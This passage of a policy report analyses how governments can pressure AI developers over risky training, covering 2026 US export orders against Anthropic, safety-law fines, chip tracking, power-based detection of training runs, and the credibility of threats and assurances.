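Anthropic could not ignore its own government as Moonshot had ignored a foreign one. On a Friday in June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, explained on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. The letter therefore covered foreign users in New York as well as those in London, and foreigners on Anthropic's own staff.

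The White House and Anthropic disagree about whether there was a proper threat before the order. White House officials called the order a last resort. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Anthropic said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details of the alleged flaw, and that nobody had genuinely asked it to cooperate. If Anthropic is right, it had almost no chance to comply before the penalty.

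The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work with officials had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune (2026)). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the technique that worried the government more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company's commitments to the government included giving evaluators earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and providing computing power for government testing and research. Some of these commitments extended work it was already doing.

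Anthropic did all this while maintaining that the government had overreacted. In its tests, its much weaker Haiku 4.5 could write the same attack demonstration as Fable. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research behind the order at Anthropic's request, concluded that the controls were harming American cybersecurity. A home government can evidently get a developer to comply with an order the developer considers mistaken. It can also influence companies it has given no orders. OpenAI limited the release of its most advanced model, citing similar concerns from the White House.

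The order did not restrict training, but a similar one could. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), as many as 70% of the technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad. Some are now US citizens, whom the rule would not affect. But if officials sent a similar letter about a model still in training, the developer would have to keep many of its engineers away from the model or get licences for them. This would probably slow the training run considerably, even if the letter did not mention training. The developer might challenge such an order in court.

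Graylin and Rosenwasser are nearly right to call the June order the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 that covered the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

### The Pentagon demands fewer limits

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to cancel a contract worth up to $200 million and to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies to meet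 defence needs.

He set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic let it pass. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon applied the label in March. CEPA notes that the Pentagon had reserved this label for foreign adversaries and had never before given it to an American company. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. The company was still in litigation with the administration when the Fable order arrived in June.

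This threat failed even though it had nearly everything that Bessent's lacked. The demand was specific, the deadline was clear, and the Pentagon could read the contract to see whether Anthropic had complied. The contract was small beside Anthropic's other business, but the label endangered many more sales, and the company could not have known that a court would help it. Anthropic seems to have considered keeping the two limits worth the loss. A model of coercion that counts only money, such as the one in the first section, would have predicted the wrong outcome unless it assigned a large monetary value to the company's principles and reputation.

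The dispute was about how the armed forces could use a finished model, not about training. It still matters for proposals to give governments more power over training, because the government used its leverage to make a developer less careful. If a law let officials cut off a developer for training recklessly, they could also use it against one they thought trained too cautiously, unless the law specified the permitted grounds.

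### A standing threat against training

In May 2025, BIS published a statement that is the closest thing in American policy to a threat against risky training. BIS warned foreign companies that it might add them to the Entity List for training AI models on behalf of companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, as Mondaq reported.

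BIS also warned suppliers that they may need a licence to sell advanced chips, or to transfer chips already in a data centre, if they know that someone will use them to train such a model. The same applies to Americans who provide support services. BIS defined training broadly, as feeding a model large quantities of data and using algorithms to evaluate and improve its output.

Like a rule against risky training, the statement usefully applies before anyone has used a model, based on what the model could do. But it would be hard to apply. Most general models can give a military analyst some help, and a developer may not know until after training whether a model can help make a weapon. BIS set no compute threshold and named no test that a developer could run to show it was complying. The statement also does not cover loss of control, and it offers no benefit to a Chinese developer that trains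 carefully. It threatens the foreign company doing the training, which will often find it easier to drop its Chinese customers than to vet their models.

American developers training models for themselves face no equivalent threat from the bureau.

### Fines and the cost of a training run

Three laws allow fines against leading developers for breaking safety rules, and each sets the maximum fine differently. The fines punish failures to assess risks, report incidents or keep to published plans. None of the laws forbids a training run because it is dangerous.

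The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose systemic risks, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses such risks. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Graylin and Rosenwasser give it as 7% or €35 million, which is the maximum for practices the Act bans outright.

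California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. It could therefore fine a developer for continuing to train at a given level of risk only if the developer had promised to pause at that level. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the legislature originally passed.

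A frontier training run costs far more than the American fines. Training Grok 4 took perhaps 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so the run would need roughly 350 million H100-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, it would cost about $700 million, excluding staff, experiments and failed runs. Developers are probably spending more on their largest runs now.

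| Law | Maximum fine | Compared with a $700 million run |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.14% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.14%, then 0.43% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 100% if turnover is about $23 billion |

California's maximum penalty would pay for about five hours of computing on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The European maximum could equal the cost of the whole training run, but only for a company with large sales. A start-up with little revenue could train an equally dangerous model and face a penalty of at most €15 million.

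Even the European maximum fine, 3% of turnover, looks small compared with what a developer expects to gain. In the first section's example, continuing a run was worth $2 billion and the chance of punishment was 30%. A fine would have to exceed $6.7 billion to make stopping worthwhile, and only a company with annual sales of more than $220 billion could be fined that much. Fines also bring bad publicity, and a company that breaks several rules can be fined several times. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which could cost far more than the fine, but a developer could avoid such an order by not selling the model in Europe.

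### Why some companies gave way

ZTE, G42 and, in June, Anthropic all depended on something that Washington controlled and that they could not quickly replace. Moonshot was less dependent, partly because the United States had already restricted the chips it might otherwise have withheld. But dependence doesn't explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February and then complied with the Commerce Department in June. In February it could lawfully refuse the demand, and complying would have meant abandoning limits it had publicly defended. In June it faced a legal order, and it could meet the government's concern by adding a safeguard, something it did anyway.

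The companies that complied also kept their main business. ZTE went on selling phones, G42 got its chips and Anthropic got its models back. An order to abandon a frontier training run would require a developer to give up more, since its investors are paying for the next model. A temporary pause with a stated test for resuming would be closer to the demands that companies have accepted.

| Case | Demand | Penalty and likely cost | Could outsiders check? | What the company did |
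|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | Pay, replace managers, accept monitors | Ban on US supplies, already in force; stopped its main operations | Yes, from inside the company | Yielded within two months |
| G42, 2023–24 | Cut Chinese ties | Loss of US chips; would have badly hurt its AI plans | Equipment yes, investments less so | Yielded and later got chips |
| Moonshot, July 2026 | Stop distilling US models | Entity List or financial sanctions; uncertain cost | Only in part | Released Kimi K3 on schedule |
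| Anthropic and the Pentagon, February 2026 | Drop two limits on military use | Loss of a contract worth up to $200 million, and of sales to contractors | Yes, in the contract | Refused and sued |
| Anthropic and the Commerce Department, June 2026 | Block foreign access; fix a jailbreak | Export controls; took two models offline for 18 days | Yes, within hours | Complied and added safeguards |

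## Can outsiders see risky training in time?

A developer that starts a forbidden training run is betting that nobody will check, as ZTE's managers probably were. In the first section's example, the developer stops complying once it thinks the chance of detection (d) is below 40%.

To detect risky training, a sender has to find the chips, establish that they are training a model and not just running one, estimate how much compute the run will use, judge whether the result will be dangerous, and identify the developer. It also has to do all this before the run ends. If each of these six requirements is met 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of detection, d, is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%, and the developer complies. At 85% each, d is 38%, so the sender misses most runs and the developer carries on. The requirements are not really independent, because one engineer who talks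 to the authorities could settle most of them at once.

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to follow. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could therefore track every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre if they agreed to.

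Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which puts a loose upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

An owner's name doesn't reveal where the chips are. Since November 2025, Epoch AI has kept a public database of large AI data centres, which it finds through satellite images, building permits and company statements (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). The sites that Koopmanschap and Barten found in it held only 15% of the chips, but Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites. Those go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Construction still takes longer than a training run, so a sender watching building sites may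 get many months of warning.

Outsiders can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s the equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for spotting data centres in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

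The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. Such a site may be harder to hide while it is being built than once it is running. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a 100,000-chip data centre on the seabed is technically possible, but that satellites watching shipyards and cable-laying vessels would probably reveal its construction.

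Even a perfect map of data centres would not show what each one is used for. Epoch AI's *data centers* notes that companies may use the same site to experiment on, train and deploy models.

### Nvidia's location tool

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that rent out its chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool will let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips when the Commerce Department audits them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). The tool was voluntary when Nvidia introduced it a year earlier, so a smuggler could decline to install it (Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*).

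The operator installs software that reports on each chip's condition. Nvidia estimates where a chip is by measuring the delay in its communication with the company's servers (TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*). Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away and so cannot be in China. A longer delay proves little, because a busy network also causes delays.

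The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start, which generations of chips it will cover or what will happen to companies that refuse. Nvidia acknowledges that the cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and unaltered works only on the two newest generations. This leaves out the H100 and H200. Nvidia also cannot switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong place.

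Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to carry some means of showing whether anyone has diverted them. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The semiconductor industry's trade association had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

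The requirement's strictness would depend on the method the Commerce Department chose. Under the version a House committee passed in March, the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could require only periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that companies can move chips out before an expected inspection. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits to guard against the same problem.

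Better tracking would make smuggling harder, but it would not show who is using a chip. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia that are where they should be. To identify the developer, the government imposing the controls needs the cloud company's customer records. The November rule on remote access pushes suppliers to ask about these. Tracking may also drive away the customers Washington most wants to watch. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, and customers who switch to Huawei will have chips that do not send location data to an American company.

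### Recognising a training run

During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to share their results, roughly once a second. A data centre's power use rises and falls with this cycle. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, these swings reached tens of megawatts, as Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Chips that answer users' requests also use power unevenly, but not in step with one another.

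Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter on a data centre's power supply could detect this rhythm. The rhythm drifts because one slow chip holds up all the rest. A method that looked for a fixed frequency recognised 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately. Their method tracks the rhythm as it drifts. Given five minutes of data, it recognised at least 96% of runs that nobody was trying to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

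They also simulated eight ways of disguising a run. Only extreme versions of one disguise often escaped detection, and a day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised that way. In small experiments, the disguise that hid runs best nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model. Some of the runs that escaped detection would have escaped a test of any length.

The results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated power data and have yet to test the method on a real data centre. Somebody also has to install the meter and keep the operator from tampering with it. A government can order that on its own soil, but one threatening a foreign developer would need the host country's help.

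Other methods of checking have similar problems. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six that could back one another up: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually rely on a system combining them. But without much more research, operators could probably get round the first three. States could start using the other three soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a developer with loyal staff.

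Whistleblowers and spies may be the only way to learn some important facts, such as what a training run is for and how carefully the developer is testing the model. Published models are easy to examine, but developers release them only after training ends.

### A line that both sides can recognise

Even if a sender found a training run and identified the developer, it would not know how dangerous the model would be, and often the developer wouldn't either. If the sender simply forbade dangerous training, the two sides would argue over forecasts, and a developer could honestly believe it was complying.

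A threat therefore needs a line that both sides can recognise beforehand. The developer needs it to know what to avoid, and the sender needs it to know when to act. Other governments also need it if they are to see the penalty as enforcing a rule rather than attacking a rival. In Taiwan, the line was a ban on reprocessing spent nuclear fuel.

A compute threshold is the nearest equivalent in AI. A developer has to plan how much compute it will use before it starts, and outsiders can roughly estimate the amount by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Suppose a sender has set a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and sees 30,000 H100s running for 90 days. The chips would perform about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 40% of their rated speed, which is under the limit, and about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> at 50%, which is over it. The developer might also have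 split the time between several smaller runs. When the estimate is close to the limit, the sender would have to see the developer's records to know whether it complied.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. As Baker and colleagues point out, a sender could prove that a training run stayed under a compute limit without knowing whether the limit addressed the risk it was worried about. Nobody could have told from Kimi K3's training compute alone that it would rival the best American models at one kind of coding but not at hacking. A limit on pretraining also misses improvements developers make afterward, through more post-training or by letting the model work longer on each problem.

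Experts disagree widely about how much computation to allow in a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with a firm limit, one at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, one at 10<sup>25</sup> and two at 10<sup>27</sup>. A 90-day run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations takes about 320,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations over the same period takes about 320, too few for satellites to pick out. The proposal with the lowest limit would therefore also require monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

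### How the line moves

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, according to published estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). At the low end of that range, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would take 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>3</sup>, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, three years later. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then allow 27 times the compute needed to train that model.

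The table shows how many H100s would be needed to train that model in 90 days, at 40% of their rated speed.

| Years later | Compute if the need falls 3× a year | H100s | Compute if it falls 60× a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 11,000 | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 540 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 9 |
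| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Less than 1 |

At the slow rate, it takes about 13 months for the run to drop below 10,000 H100s, the fewest that satellites can reliably find. At the fast rate, it takes less than four months. The fast rate is unlikely to last three years, since a single chip could by then do the work of 32,000. But even the slow rate gives a sender little more than a year, and a developer could halve the number of chips by taking twice as long.

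The sender could lower its limit each year to keep up. But a lower limit would cover more developers and more harmless models, and a limit that changes every year is harder for both sides to recognise. Governments could instead try to restrict research into efficient training, but they would struggle to detect that research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that AI research needs relatively few chips, and that chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much of a physical trace.

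Distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, also makes detection harder. If developers can do this efficiently, no single site needs to be large enough to attract attention. Barnett suggests watching for unusual data traffic between sites, but concedes that a skilled operator might disguise it.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and may not notice, because there is no clear point of no return. But he notes that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. Those who think large training runs are hard to hide are mostly describing the present, while Barnett is worried about the future.

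They are also partly describing different developers. Efficiency gains help followers more than leaders, so the first developer to reach a new level of ability will probably still use one of the largest clusters. For some years yet, a sender can expect to detect that training run. It is much less likely to detect a follower reaching the same level a year or two later. A threat based on detection could therefore delay the first dangerous model of a given kind without stopping followers from training similar ones later. That delay would be most useful if people used it to prepare for a time when many developers could train such a model.

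### When detection comes too late

Kimpson and colleagues' method can recognise most runs within hours, but governments take much longer to act, and a training run may last only three months. The United States and Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year before Washington put it on the Entity List, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026).

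Once a training run is over, the sender has lost most of what it wanted. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful. The largest open models are about one terabyte each, which fits on a portable drive, and training usually leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett points out that no one knows how to prove that a developer has deleted them all. The sender can still punish the developer, which may deter the next run.

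A government can gain time by watching for data centre construction and asking who will use a new site, and for what, long before the chips arrive. If it acted that early, it would have much weaker evidence, because a large data centre doesn't prove that anyone plans to break the rules.

### What false alarms do

False alarms are one source of a, the chance that a developer suffers the penalty even though it complied. Suppose the sender wrongly accuses a compliant developer with a chance f and, as with genuine violations, punishes a share e of those it accuses. Then a equals f × e, and complying is worthwhile only when

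(d − f) × e × C > G

In the example, e × C is $5 billion and G is $2 billion, so d has to exceed f by more than 40 percentage points. If the sender detects 60% of forbidden runs and wrongly accuses 5% of compliant developers, the gap is 55 points and the threat works. If the sender instead acts on weaker evidence, and so detects 80% of forbidden runs but wrongly accuses 45% of compliant developers, the gap shrinks to 35 points. The developer then goes ahead with its run, even though the sender is catching more violators.

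Very low error rates can still produce many false accusations if violations are rare. If 1,000 data centres had meters and one was secretly training a forbidden model, Kimpson and colleagues' test would have about an 87% chance of catching that run over a day when its operator used the best disguise. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test would also flag about one innocent site, so an alarm would be slightly more likely to be false than true.

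Real data centres would probably set off more false alarms than simulated ones. Kimpson and colleagues warn that some ordinary work, such as running a finished model through large batches of tests, has a rhythm similar to that of training. A developer that had paused training to test its model thoroughly might therefore appear to be still training.

Governments could inspect a site before punishing anyone, but a developer may refuse because inspectors could expose its models, data or code to theft. When governments suspect a state of having a nuclear programme, they can presume it is guilty if it refuses inspection. If they presumed the same of AI developers, they would punish some compliant ones for protecting their secrets. Baker and colleagues hope that technology can check a training run without revealing its contents, though much of that technology does not exist yet.

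Suspicion burdens honest customers even when no penalty follows. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, said that honest customers who had passed every check now faced a new layer of compliance (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He also said his company would gladly use Nvidia's location tool if it helped those customers get approval, so some companies will accept monitoring when they expect to gain from being cleared.

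## When does a developer believe the threat, and trust that complying will end it?

Detecting a forbidden training run does little to deter a developer that doesn't expect the sender to act. In the first section's example, the sender punishes half of the runs it detects (e = 50%) and never punishes a developer that complies (a = 0). With a 60% chance of detection, the developer complies if it thinks e is above 33%. If it sees a 15% chance of being punished even when it complies, it complies only if it thinks e is above 58%. The developer has to estimate both e and a from what the sender has done before and what the sender would lose by carrying out the threat.

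### Threats that hurt the sender

Once a developer has defied a threat, the sender often has little to gain by punishing it. Punishment cannot undo the training run, and a trade ban costs both sides money. A developer that foresees this will doubt the threat, so the sender has to make backing down harder for itself.

A government can make its threat more believable by writing the penalty into law, as Congress did with nuclear sanctions in the 1970s, when it made presidents justify each waiver. It can also commit itself publicly, although political scientists disagree about whether voters punish leaders who make empty threats. Partners help if they stop their own companies from taking over the banned trade. But all these measures also make the penalty harder to lift. A president cannot promise to end a ban that only Congress can repeal, and a partner may keep its own sanctions in place.

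Even a legal penalty needs a government willing to enforce it, usually against its own companies. Strict enforcement puts pressure on the target, but the sanctioning country's companies also lose business, which foreign competitors may pick up. Using a game-theoretic model of this tradeoff, Bapat and Kwon (2014) conclude in *When Are Sanctions Effective?* that governments often have an incentive not to enforce their own sanctions.

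Suppose a government values a developer's compliance at $5 billion and thinks strict enforcement of a chip export ban has a 40% chance of securing it. Enforcement is then worth $2 billion to the government. If enforcement would lose a domestic chipmaker $1 billion, the government enforces the ban. If the chipmaker would lose $3 billion, the government allows the exports, and a developer that can work this out ignores the threat. A foreign competitor makes enforcement less worthwhile because it takes the chipmaker's customers and also supplies the developer, which reduces the chance that enforcement will work.

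Before the controls tightened, Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, and China provided 13% of its revenue, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Washington could therefore cost Nvidia a lot of money by blocking those sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months to sell there again. He argued that keeping American chipmakers out could help their Chinese competitors, which is much the same problem that Bapat and Kwon describe.

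### Four American reversals

Since January 2025 Washington has dropped, loosened or suspended four restrictions on AI chips or the companies that buy them.

| Restriction | What Washington did | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Published it in January 2025 and dropped it in May | Formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Limits on H20 sales to China | Imposed them in April 2025 and let sales resume in July | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
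| Ban on H200 sales to China | Announced approved sales in December 2025 and began case-by-case review in January 2026 | Policy still allows licences, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Affiliates Rule | Put it into force in September 2025 and suspended it in November | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

In its last week, the Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule, which would have used licences to manage the spread of AI computing power around the world. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled American innovation (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*). It formally rescinded the rule 18 months later, in the same document as the remote-access rule. An election can therefore remove a threat before anyone tests it, so a developer planning its data centres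 years ahead has to guess who will be in office when they open.

The H200 decision was more deliberate. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that selling China an older chip while withholding the newest ones would slow its effort to make its own chips. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, each for up to 75,000 chips. Exports to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers.

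The government also charges a 25% duty on H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China, which gives it a financial interest in sales it might later threaten to stop. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the three months to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If all of these chips had been H200s and the duty had applied to the full price, the government would have collected $600 million.

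Each reversal may have been justified, but a Chinese developer would notice that none of the four was a reward for changing how a developer trained its models. Washington relaxed these controls because of a change of president, its own commercial and strategic calculations or, in the case of the Affiliates Rule, Chinese retaliation.

### How China used rare earths

A company on the Entity List can often get around it by buying through a subsidiary that is not on the list. The Affiliates Rule closed this loophole by automatically covering any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. It took effect on 29 September 2025, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

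On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The controls covered the minerals and technology in which they made up at least 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Trump threatened a 100% duty on Chinese goods and a ban on critical software. After he met Xi in South Korea at the end of the month, both sides retreated. China suspended its October controls for a year, and Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

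China had retaliated in a similar way before. In December 2024, after new American chip restrictions, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)).

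Countersanctions like these lower e by raising the sender's cost of carrying out its threat. They also hurt manufacturers outside the AI industry, which then have a reason to lobby against the original penalty. In the invented example, the government was willing to enforce the ban because enforcement was worth $2 billion to it and cost its chipmaker $1 billion. If countersanctions cost other industries another $2 billion, the total cost would be $3 billion, and the government would no longer enforce the ban.

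The Affiliates Rule may not have provoked the October controls. The two governments were also fighting over tariffs, and Beijing had probably prepared the controls earlier, since ten days is very little time to draft such broad rules. But Washington gave up the Affiliates Rule to get the controls suspended, so for now, listing a developer such as Moonshot would not automatically cover its subsidiaries.

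Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but the two governments extended them to 10 January 2027. China also extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January. Neither government has repealed any of these measures, and China still requires licences for the three minerals and forbids their export to American military users. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that the Affiliates Rule will return in January unless BIS acts. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) says the rule's future may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy.

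### Then Washington tightened the rules

Despite this record, a developer would have been wrong to expect Washington to back down in November 2026. BIS issued the remote-access rule on 15 November, while the two governments were negotiating over their trade truce and four days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures. Nine days after the rule came out, the ministry instead extended the relief on minerals. Beijing may be waiting to see what happens when the truce runs out in January, but Washington had faced no obvious consequences by early December.

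The rule may also cost American companies less than it seems. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that it could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting for chips. If she is right, Bapat and Kwon's reasoning suggests that Washington will find the rule fairly easy to enforce, and that threats to withhold chips are most believable when chips are scarce. If demand fell, Nvidia would have much more reason to fight for its Chinese customers.

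Suppliers took the tightening seriously. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* (2026). Nvidia stopped shipping Hopper chips to China despite having permission, and set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026). Nvidia did not explain the halt, and Beijing was already blocking many of the imports. Still, a supplier with many other customers has little reason to risk breaking the rules for one of them. Washington may therefore find it easier to deter the companies that sell computing power than the developers that use it.

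The new firmness may not last. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. National Law Review links the rule's speed to the Megaspeed allegations and to Huang's sudden resignation from Nvidia. Huang, a prominent supporter of chip sales to China, soon returned to his job. BIS's treatment of data-centre operators that miss the February deadline for licences will be better evidence of its firmness than the announcement. For now, a Chinese developer has good reason to expect restrictions but little idea how long they will last.

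### Why a target resists when it expects punishment either way

Schelling argued that a threat has to give its target a choice. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the target believes the implied promise not to shoot if they stop. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) write that scholars have since written far more about making threats believable than about making such promises believable. They argue that a powerful sender has particular trouble with the promise because it can so easily make further demands.

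They tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to some islands administered by Japan, and threatened to put pressure on American forces nearby if it refused. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

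When China had kept the earlier deal, people trusted it more, believed its threat just as much, and were about 13% less willing to resist its demand. On five-point scales, Chinese military superiority added 0.40 points to people's belief in the threat but took 0.18 points off their belief that China would stop after getting its way. Overall, military superiority still made people less willing to resist. The participants were ordinary citizens reacting to a short story, and China's past behaviour explained less than 2% of the variation in their answers. The experiment is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

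The trade-off matters more when detection is poor, because a sender can punish only the violations it finds. Suppose a tougher policy raises e by 10 percentage points and a by 5. If the sender detects 60% of forbidden runs, d × e rises by 6 points, more than the rise in a, and the threat becomes slightly stronger. If it detects only 40%, d × e rises by just 4 points and the threat becomes weaker.

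Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this problem the assurance dilemma and uses it to explain why strong states get their way only about a third of the time. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, applies it to the case of Japan. In 1941, Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. After Washington restricted those sales, Japan offered significant concessions on 28 August. President Roosevelt responded with two more conditions. Japan offered further concessions the next day, and Washington ended the talks. The two sides tried again in November, until Washington made ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and they chose war.

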